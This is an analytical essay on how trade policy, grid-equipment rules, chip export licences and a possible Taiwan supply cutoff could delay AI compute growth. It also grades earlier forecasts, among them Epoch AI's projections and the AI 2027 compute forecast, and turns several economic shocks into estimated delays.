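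The proposed tariffs exempt servers, chips and most chipmaking equipment, but Chinese technology products would face an extra tariff of up to 10 percent, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Lithium-ion batteries, which many data centers use, are not on the exemption list. The increase is smaller than the headline rates suggest. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) gives the example of a Japanese product whose total tariff would rise from 12.5 to 15 percent under the proposal.

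### What a tariff adds to the cost

If suppliers pass on the whole tariff, it raises the cost of a data center by

cost increase = tariff rate × the item's share of the total cost

Suppose imported chips make up half the cost of a $50 billion site. A 25 percent tariff on them would add $6.25 billion:

25% × 50% = 12.5%

Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 4 to 7 percent to the cost of training or running AI. After the tariff, a developer with a fixed budget could buy 11 percent less compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate the developer would make up the loss in about four weeks.

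The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, has published a similar estimate. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) finds that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on data center construction, which implies that the taxed items make up about 62 percent of the cost.

Exempting chips and servers from tariffs removes nearly all of the added cost. Electrical equipment may be less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. Applying the 15 percent tariff to all of that equipment would add at most 1.5 percent to the total.

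| Case | Calculation | Added cost | On a $50 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on chips and servers | 25% × 62% | 15.6% | $7.8 billion |
| Tariff on chips only | 25% × 50% | 12.5% | $6.25 billion |
| Chips and servers exempt, grid equipment taxed | 15% × 10% | 1.5% | $750 million |

Duties on steel and copper for the building would add a little more. The last row also assumes that the July duties don't apply to servers. A 10 percent duty on servers would raise the total by another 6 percent.

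High tariffs can cost a site more than expensive electricity or delay. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of a 100-megawatt site, moderate tariffs cost less than half as much as a doubling of electricity prices or a year's delay. But such a site costs about $5 billion to build and equip, so CCIA's 15.6 percent would come to $780 million, more than either the doubling or the delay. Tariffs therefore rank below those two problems only while most of the hardware is exempt or the rates are low.

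CCIA also estimates that the full tariff would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That probably overstates how much compute would be lost. The $900 billion is about 16 percent of what hyperscalers would spend over five years at Vanguard's forecast rate, so CCIA seems to expect companies to cut investment roughly in proportion to the added cost. But hyperscalers raised their spending plans in 2026 even though memory became several times more expensive.

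Chips are also scarce, so any that American buyers gave up would probably go to someone else. Sellers might also absorb part of the tariff. If Nvidia cut the price of a $40,000 chip to $32,000, a buyer paying a 25 percent tariff would spend the same as before, and Nvidia would still receive $22,000 more than it pays its suppliers. While supply is this tight, a US tariff would mainly change who pays and where the chips go.

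CCIA also cites trade with Mexico, which supplies many servers for American data centers. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that a tariff would only make an expensive product more expensive. However, part of the increase in value reflects better machines, since an AI server from 2025 does far more work than an ordinary server from 2019.

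### Why governments grant exemptions

The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). In this proclamation, Trump aims to encourage domestic production but also argues that some imported chips speed up American AI innovation. A full tariff would tax data centers well before new American factories could supply them.

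Exemptions are also useful in negotiations. Under a deal announced in January, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, backed by at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, in return for lower tariffs, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). Taiwan says its chips will be exempt from tariffs up to a quota and face a rate of at most 15 percent beyond it, 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported in November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised similar treatment for individual companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

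Lobbying probably helped secure the exemptions too, though nobody can say how much, because the government had its own reasons to protect the AI buildout. Tariffs look harmless to AI partly because officials exempted the goods on which a tariff would do the most damage. The small effect seen in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what a tariff without exemptions would do, though it is good evidence of how this government behaves.

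The exemption for data centers could still end. The Commerce Department was due to give the president an update on data center chips by July 1, which would help decide the exemption's future. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, noted in late August that the department had not published the update. By October the administration was reportedly developing a second tariff that would cover servers, but it had not announced the rates by late November.

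Past tariff threats have not reliably predicted what importers end up paying. Trump said in February 2025 that he planned a 25 percent chip tariff by April, and in August he threatened 100 percent. The tariff that took effect in January 2026 applied to two kinds of chip and exempted most of their American buyers.

### Trade rules that act through energy

American imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. Unlike chips, much of this equipment has no tariff exemption. In April the government began charging metals tariffs on the full value of a covered product instead of the value of its metal, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Resets Section 232 Metals Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs may soon cover more products. SteelOrbis' *US proposes expanding Section 232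 tariffs to 14 additional derivative product categories* (2026) lists certain electric cables among the proposed additions, and Hawkins' *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs* (2026) reports plans to tax a wider range of copper goods.

The cost formula understates the importance of power equipment because it leaves out delays. Large transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take as long as five years, and one missing part can hold up a whole site. If a one-gigawatt site brings in $10 billion of revenue a year, opening it three months late costs $2.5 billion in sales, while the tariff on its electrical equipment would cost at most $750 million.

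RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines how disruptions to imports could reduce the power available for AI. RAND, an American research organization, listed 220 kinds of equipment that large AI data centers need, from power lines to backup batteries. Its researchers scored the critical ones on several signs of vulnerability:

- how concentrated their suppliers are
- how many importers there are
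- how much trade in them fluctuates
- whether imports are declining

Equipment for generating electricity generally scored as more vulnerable than equipment for transmitting it. Gas turbines and large transformers were among the most vulnerable in their categories.

The researchers then modeled hypothetical disruptions. Those affecting key equipment for grid-connected power could cut available net generating capacity by about 7 to 31 percent by 2030, compared with a case without extra delays. Those affecting data center batteries could cut effective capacity by about 8 percent. Leaving the grid would not avoid the problem, because on-site power plants need many of the same parts.

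If the power available to AI fell by the same 7 to 31 percent but kept growing, AI would be delayed by about one to five months, assuming the power that chips need doubles every ten months. The upper end is much longer than the four-week delay that a 25 percent chip tariff might cause.

These percentages show what could happen under particular scenarios, not what RAND expects. The vulnerability scores also have limits, because imports can fall when buyers need less of a product, not only when they can't get it. *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo, October) recommends using import data to decide what to investigate, not to confirm shortages. It found that a single foreign supplier provided more than 95 percent of US imports of nuclear reactors, production well equipment and hydraulic turbines. Few data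 centers due before 2030 will depend on any of those. Gas turbines matter much more, but developers have already found substitutes for them.

### The August 2026 emergency order

On August 26, 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the power system. The order argues that such equipment could contain hidden means of remote access, and that AI and data centers have made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. The Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) gives the text. It lets the Energy Department block a purchase, import or installation when two conditions hold:

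1. The equipment, or a critical part or piece of software in it, comes from a supplier tied to a "covered" foreign country or entity.
2. The transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a disruption of supply.

Covered countries include those under US arms embargoes, such as China, and the department can add others. The equipment includes transformers, turbines, large batteries and backup generators. The department can also order owners to disconnect or remove equipment after considering whether they can get a safe replacement.

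National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* stresses that the order is not a blanket ban, and much depends on rules due by December 24. The order applies to transactions "initiated" after August 26 but does not define the word. A developer that ordered a Chinese battery in July for delivery in December can't be sure it will be allowed to keep the battery. Lenders and utilities may therefore avoid any supplier the rules might later cover, which would remove more equipment from the market than the government bans.

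Industry groups support the aim of protecting the grid. But some object to judging equipment by where it was made rather than what it can do, and warn that this could discourage investment, according to Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*. The order is likely to delay some projects, especially those that rely on Chinese batteries. The total delay could be small if the rules target a few risky products, or several months if they exclude whole countries before other suppliers can expand.

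If those delays occur, they will look like a power shortage. A forecaster who counted them only as an energy problem would miss the trade rule that caused them.

### Rules on where chips can go

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The United States and 18 close allies would have had no national limit, while countries under arms embargoes could have imported almost none. Most other countries could have imported about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with higher limits for governments and companies that met security conditions. Approved American companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of the countries with the 50,000 limit.

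The Abilene data center has about 20 times the default national limit, so the rule would have kept frontier-scale sites out of most countries unless an approved company built them. The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the rule's effects are unknown.

The government went back to deciding case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two licenses covered

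70,000 × 2.5 = 175,000 H100-equivalents

or about 1 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A larger plan for the UAE reportedly allowed up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about 8 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

When the supply of chips limits compute, licenses like these change where the compute is but not how much there is, because a chip that Abu Dhabi can't buy goes to Texas instead. Licenses can change the total when power is the limit. Suppose companies have 10 gigawatts' worth of chips, American sites have power for 9 and Gulf sites have power for 1. All the chips can run if the Gulf sites get licenses, but otherwise 1 gigawatt's worth sits idle until American sites get more power.

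Even then, the effect on the world total would probably be modest. The Gulf might have hosted at most about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, and if those were lost, the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute would make up the difference in about six weeks. However, whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia has a large AI data center at all could depend on a license.

US policy on where companies build data centers has also become harder to predict. In November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad, without giving a rate, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. A tariff on servers would encourage companies to build abroad, but this tax would discourage it, so a company could not avoid both by moving.

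### A cutoff of Taiwan's chips

The largest trade risk to AI is a war, blockade or export ban that could stop most shipments of chips and servers from Taiwan. Such a disruption has never happened. TSMC makes about 90 percent of leading-edge logic chips, mostly in Taiwan. The United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers, and Taiwan alone supplies $86 billion of American computing equipment.

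If TSMC's factories closed, existing chips would keep working, so AI services would not stop. If TSMC could still package and ship unfinished chips, working compute could keep growing for about seven months, because finishing the chips would take 16 weeks and installing them another three months. If nothing could leave Taiwan, growth would slow after about three months.

To estimate the effect of a longer cutoff, set the world's stock of AI compute at 1 and assume that it normally grows 2.6-fold a year. New chips add 1.6 in the first year. If a cutoff removed 90 percent of that supply and the remaining factories kept their output steady, they would add 0.16 a year. After two years the stock would be

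normal growth: 2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 6.8

with a cutoff: 1 + 0.16 + 0.16 ≈ 1.3

The world would have about a fifth as much compute as it otherwise would, a setback of about 20 months. TSMC's Arizona factories and older factories elsewhere might make up some of the loss, but new factories would take two to three years to build. China already makes most of Huawei's chips at home, so the American lead in compute would probably shrink.

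Forecasters can't determine from past data how likely such a cutoff is. TSMC has operated since 1987 without one. If the risk had been the same every year, that 39-year record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any yearly risk from zero to about 7 percent. The risk also changes with politics, so even that range could be wrong. The Strait of Hormuz had stayed open through earlier conflicts, but shipping through it mostly stopped in 2026.

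If a 20-month setback has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the average loss is about 12 days per year of exposure. At 7 percent, it is about six weeks. Those averages are similar to the delay from a 25 percent chip tariff, but in most years there would be no setback, and in one year the growth of compute would nearly stop.

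## How have forecasts built on these factors held up?

Several forecasts of AI's growth are now old enough to compare with what happened. Most are based on training compute, chips, power or money, and very few include a number that depends on trade policy.

### The slowdown predicted in 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in *AI and Compute* that the compute used to train the largest models could not keep doubling about every 3.4 months, as it had since 2012. That pace is equivalent to 11.5-fold growth a year.

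Lohn and Musser extended that trend and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates. The trend implied that by the end of 2021, a model would take about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $450 million to train. By June 2026, training one model would cost more than US GDP. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would reach that level by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so.

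They also doubted that there would be enough chips, or that developers could coordinate them. On the old trend, a model finished in December 2025 would have needed every GPU in every data center for three years. Chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, and some experts questioned whether developers could split a model across many more chips than they had used for GPT-3.

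The trend did break. Extended to July 2025, it would have reached

8.6 × 10²⁵ × 11.5^3.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

which is about 900 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. The argument about cost was sound, but the doubts about coordination were not. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 chips, and xAI later built a cluster of more than 100,000 to train Grok 3.

Lohn and Musser's advice has held up less well than their forecast. They expected progress to depend more on better methods and specialized applications, and urged governments to invest in talent instead of just outspending rivals on compute. Yet Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and general-purpose models stayed at the center of the field. CSET later cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of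 them. That may well be true, but most researchers don't train frontier models, so the survey is weak evidence about how fast those models improve.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, also from 2022, underestimated growth. It started from a slower trend, a doubling every six months, and assumed that growth would gradually decline toward the rate of Moore's law, which it took as a doubling about every 20 months. Its central projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times the top figure. Epoch AI had described these figures as projections from past trends, not as its best guess.

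Both publications assumed that growth would slow, but one started from 11.5-fold growth a year and the other from fourfold. Actual growth has been about fivefold a year since 2020. A forecast that growth will slow is therefore hard to judge unless it includes a starting rate and a number for a particular date.

### How large could a training run be by 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

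| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Set by the design of chips and networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

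Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch expected power to limit the size of training runs first, followed by chips. Latency is also a limit, because some calculations in training have to happen one after another, however many chips a developer has.

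To estimate the power needed, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on a cluster drawing up to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, calculations with less precise numbers would double efficiency again, and training would last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise by a factor of only

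5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

to roughly 6 gigawatts.

The forecast for training compute is on track so far. To meet it, the largest training run would have to grow 400-fold from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 by the end of 2030, or threefold a year. That is well below the historical rate, although the largest runs may have grown less than threefold in the past year.

The supply of chips also looks sufficient. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and then doubles each year, it will reach about 830 million by the end of 2030. A developer with an eighth of that total would have just over 100 million, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the number available for one training run. An eighth is in line with OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, an estimated 10 to 15 percent.

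The prediction that power would run short first has done worse. Epoch AI expected planned factories to relieve the shortage of packaging and memory, but memory was still scarcer than power in 2026. Epoch AI also underestimated how fast companies could add power. Its central estimate had US data centers of all kinds growing from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, but SemiAnalysis forecast 21 gigawatts of new US capacity for 2026 alone, more than two-fifths of that increase. The prediction may still prove right for 2030, since power could become the tighter limit later in the decade.

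### The power needed for one run

*Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper from Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), forecast how much power developers would want, without estimating in detail whether they could get it. The method divides growth in training compute by improvements in chip efficiency and by growth in the length of training runs. With figures from the middle of the paper's ranges,

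4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8

so power would grow about 2.8-fold a year. The paper's full range was 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold, starting from runs that already drew more than 100 megawatts. By 2030, the largest run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Developers don't publish how much power their largest runs use, so the best available check on the forecast is the size of the largest data center. That site, New Carlisle, had 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The record would have to grow 1.4-fold a year to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or almost twofold a year to reach 16 gigawatts, and it has recently grown 2.3-fold a year. Even the top of the forecast therefore looks physically possible, though a developer may not want to devote a whole site to one run.

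The main uncertainty is what developers will do when they can no longer lengthen training runs. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, which would push power demand toward the top of the range, or accept slower growth in compute, in which case the largest run would need less power.

### AI 2027's forecast of chips and money

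AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the numbers for computing power.

Dean began with the supply chain. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, and chips of a given size to become 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together, these would increase new compute about 2.2-fold a year. He rounded the growth of the world's total compute to 2.25-fold a year, then estimated the share the leading developer would use.

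| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| World's AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million | 42 million running or 52 million sold, if recent growth continues |
| Leading developer's average compute in 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025 (Grok 4) |
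| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Unknown; one guess for 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Leading developer's annualized revenue in 2026 | $55 billion | $65 billion by the end of July (Anthropic) |

The OpenAI figure assumes steady exponential growth between Epoch AI's estimates of 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later.

Dean's forecasts for total compute and for the leading developer's compute were very accurate, and he correctly identified memory and packaging as the limits on chip production. He overestimated the size of training runs. Developers evidently had enough compute for larger ones but used it for other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

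His power forecast is harder to score. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate of more than 10 gigawatts for the chips sold by then, but Epoch AI has also put the figure at 30 gigawatts. The estimates may count cooling and other equipment differently.

The AI 2027 scenario predicted compute more accurately than capability. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that compute was mostly growing as predicted, while progress on all its numerical measures together ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The group said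 that most of its uncertainty about AI timelines concerned how much capability a given amount of compute would produce.

The grade depends on which measures are used. Seven of the group's 15 predictions were about compute, and giving every prediction equal weight raised the average pace to 75 percent. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was growing 1.04 times as fast as one central forecast from the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as a curve the group had published that contained an error.

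By August 2026, AI progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). This suggests that progress was catching up with the scenario, although the two grades are not directly comparable because the update dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low.

Revenue forecasts can also look wrong and then, a few months later, nearly right. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sketched AI revenue reaching an annual rate of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged in June 2026 that revenue was well behind, based on spring figures of more than $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic reached $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI reached $50 billion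 by November, which together exceed $100 billion.

### Forecasts that depend on trade policy

Dean also forecast the effect of US export controls. He expected the share of the world's AI compute owned by China's four largest technology companies to fall from 9 to 8 percent by the end of 2027. China as a whole would keep using about 12 or 13 percent, because smuggling and weak enforcement would partly offset the controls and domestic chips would remain about three years behind Nvidia's.

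In August, Lifland and colleagues still considered 12 percent a reasonable estimate of China's share. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be about 14 percent of all chips sold by the middle of 2026, or 9 percent of those likely to have been sold by the end of the year. The forecast is therefore close so far, but partly because Beijing kept out most of the H200s the United States had approved, a move Dean did not predict.

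AI 2027's political forecast for China has failed so far. In the scenario, the government merges the country's AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026 and prioritizes getting compute, but Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this. The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind the leader, close to the four-month gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August.

Other forecasts about trade have mixed records. Epoch AI's latest estimate of Huawei's chip output in 2026 is halfway between McGuire's main forecast and his most aggressive one. CSIS's estimate of tariff costs may have been right for the tariffs it considered, but the government has since exempted most of the hardware, so companies may never pay those tariffs.

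Trade policy is particularly difficult to use as a predictor because a forecaster has to predict both what governments will do and what effect it will have. US policy on chip exports to China, for example, reversed several times in 2025 and 2026. Growth in chip production is easier to forecast a year or two ahead because it depends on factories already under construction.

### Will longer projects slow growth?

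In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that investment would slow as projects grew, because larger AI projects have longer lead times (the time between planning a project and using the result). A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

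Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors unsure of their returns would want to see how one stage performed before paying for the next, so spending would increase less often as projects got longer. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that figure was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but after adjusting for longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035.

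The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. At 2.2-fold annual growth, it would have been spending $29 billion a year by mid-2026, but it committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing even faster.

Epoch AI's estimates of construction times have held up better. It expected very large data centers to take one to three years, and its November 2026 figure for a gigawatt-scale site was 2.1 years. But its forecast for Meta's Hyperion data center was too pessimistic. In 2025, Epoch AI listed Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, as due in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would take more than 1.5 gigawatts unless its chips need less than half as much power as Abilene's.

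The weakest assumption was that investors would wait for results. Developers have instead signed contracts for years of future compute before earning the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI had warned that projects could move faster than usual, citing xAI's first Colossus data center, which took 122 days to build.

Most of the predicted delay would come in the 2030s, so one year of rapid growth doesn't refute the argument. It could still prove right if lenders start insisting on seeing revenue before they finance the next round of data centers.

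### A model of slower compute growth

If compute does slow down, how much would AI capabilities slow with it? *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, answers this with a model of METR's time horizon. It uses four quantities:

- C, the compute used for training
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, the efficiency of the methods
- Y, the time horizon at 50 percent success

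The model works in three steps.

1. **Capability depends on effective compute.** Effective compute is A × C, and the time horizon is a function of it: Y = F(A × C).
2. **Experiments improve the methods.** The yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The better the methods already are, the more experiments it takes to keep improving them at the same rate. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.
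3. **Methods and experiments settle into a steady relationship.** If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A approaches λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent rates this adjustment takes months, not decades.

Whitfill and his coauthors estimate that a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454 percent, and they use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. With growth rates on a logarithmic scale,

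growth of Y = 0.454 × (growth of C + 0.95 × growth of E)

If both kinds of compute triple every year, the time horizon grows about 2.6-fold a year. If their growth rate halves, to 1.7-fold a year, the time horizon grows only 1.6-fold a year.

The figure of 0.454 comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95 percent after the researchers adjusted for models trained on too little or too much data for their size. The fit is encouraging, but it covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

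The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

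The delays grow if extra compute helps less and less. When the researchers accounted for the leveling off in their data, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

The model's key assumption is that research is limited by computing power for experiments, not by labor. This rules out a scenario in which AI systems do so much research that progress accelerates without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, because they contribute only part of the progress and their number grows slowly. A vast supply of AI systems skilled at research could make a much larger difference.

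It's too early to score this forecast, because the slowdown it describes would start around 2028. The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's more recent doubling time is much shorter, at about 131 days. The later milestones will also be hard to test, because a month of work is about 170 hours, more than ten times what METR can now measure reliably.

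### Turning five shocks into delays

The same logic can compare a rise in electricity prices with a delay in getting power, a chip shortage, a cut in spending and a tariff. If a shock reduces training and experiment compute by the same proportion, the model's other numbers cancel out and the eventual delay depends only on the size of the loss and the normal rate of growth:

delay in years = ln(normal compute / reduced compute) / ln(normal yearly growth)

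The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The world's stock of AI compute is 1 at the end of 2026 and would normally grow 2.6-fold a year, reaching 6.76 at the end of 2028.
- Each shock starts in January 2027 and lasts two years.
- Frontier developers keep the same share of the world's compute and divide it between training and experiments as before.
- Budgets don't rise to cover higher costs, and suppliers pass on the full increase.
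- Companies find no substitutes, and methods have had time to adjust to the change in experiments.

| Shock | Further assumption | Stock at end of 2028 | Compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | Electricity is 4% to 7% of the cost of compute | 6.3 to 6.5 | 4% to 7% | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Broad tariff | 25% on chips and servers, with no exemptions, adds 15.6% to the cost of all new compute | 5.98 | 11% | 7 weeks |
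| Some sites get power a year late | One-fifth of new capacity is affected | 5.93 | 12% | 7 weeks |
| Capital spending falls | Companies buy 30% less new compute than planned in both years | 5.03 | 26% | 4 months |
| Growth in chip sales halves | Sales grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold | 3.59 | 47% | 8 months |
| All sites get power a year late | Nothing due in 2027 opens until 2028 | 2.60 | 62% | 12 months |

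For the tariff, companies would normally add 5.76 units of compute over the two years. At a cost 15.6 percent higher, the same money buys 5.76 / 1.156 = 4.98, and the existing unit brings the total to 5.98. The delay is

ln(6.76 / 5.98) / ln 2.6 ≈ 0.13 years

or about seven weeks.

Halving chip growth means taking the square root of the yearly growth factor, which lowers it from 2.6 to 1.6. Companies added about 0.62 units in 2026 on these assumptions. With growth halved, they would add 0.99 in 2027 and 1.60 in 2028, instead of 1.60 and 4.16.

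The delays for electricity and tariffs are longer than they would be if estimated from the fivefold growth of the largest training runs, because total compute grows more slowly and takes longer to recover from the same loss.

The ranking of the shocks depends heavily on their size. A delay at one site in five sets AI development back about as much as the tariff does, but a delay at every site sets it back seven or eight times more. A 50 percent cut in spending would cause a seven-month delay, almost as long as the delay from halving growth in chip sales.

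If the tariff were permanent, the delay would level off at about eight weeks, because the tariff would make compute more expensive without changing how fast compute grows. But if chip sales kept growing at only half the normal rate, the delay would reach about 19 months by the end of 2030 and continue to lengthen.

Several of the assumptions make the delays too long. Other buyers would take any scarce chips one company gave up, sellers could absorb part of a tariff, and frontier developers could outbid other users. Human researchers also keep improving methods when compute is short. If they provide two-thirds of the research input and their number grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as the paper assumes for OpenAI, the delay from halved chip growth falls from about eight months to just over six.

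The delays would be longer if some methods pay off only at large scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest. They would also be longer if a halt in spending bankrupted suppliers or stopped work on new factories, because the supply of chips would then stay lower even after spending recovered.

The delays can't be added together. If chip growth halved and every site also got its power a year late, there would be 3.59 units of chips at the end of 2028 but power for only 2.60. The total delay would still be 12 months, not 20, because there would have been no power to run the missing chips.
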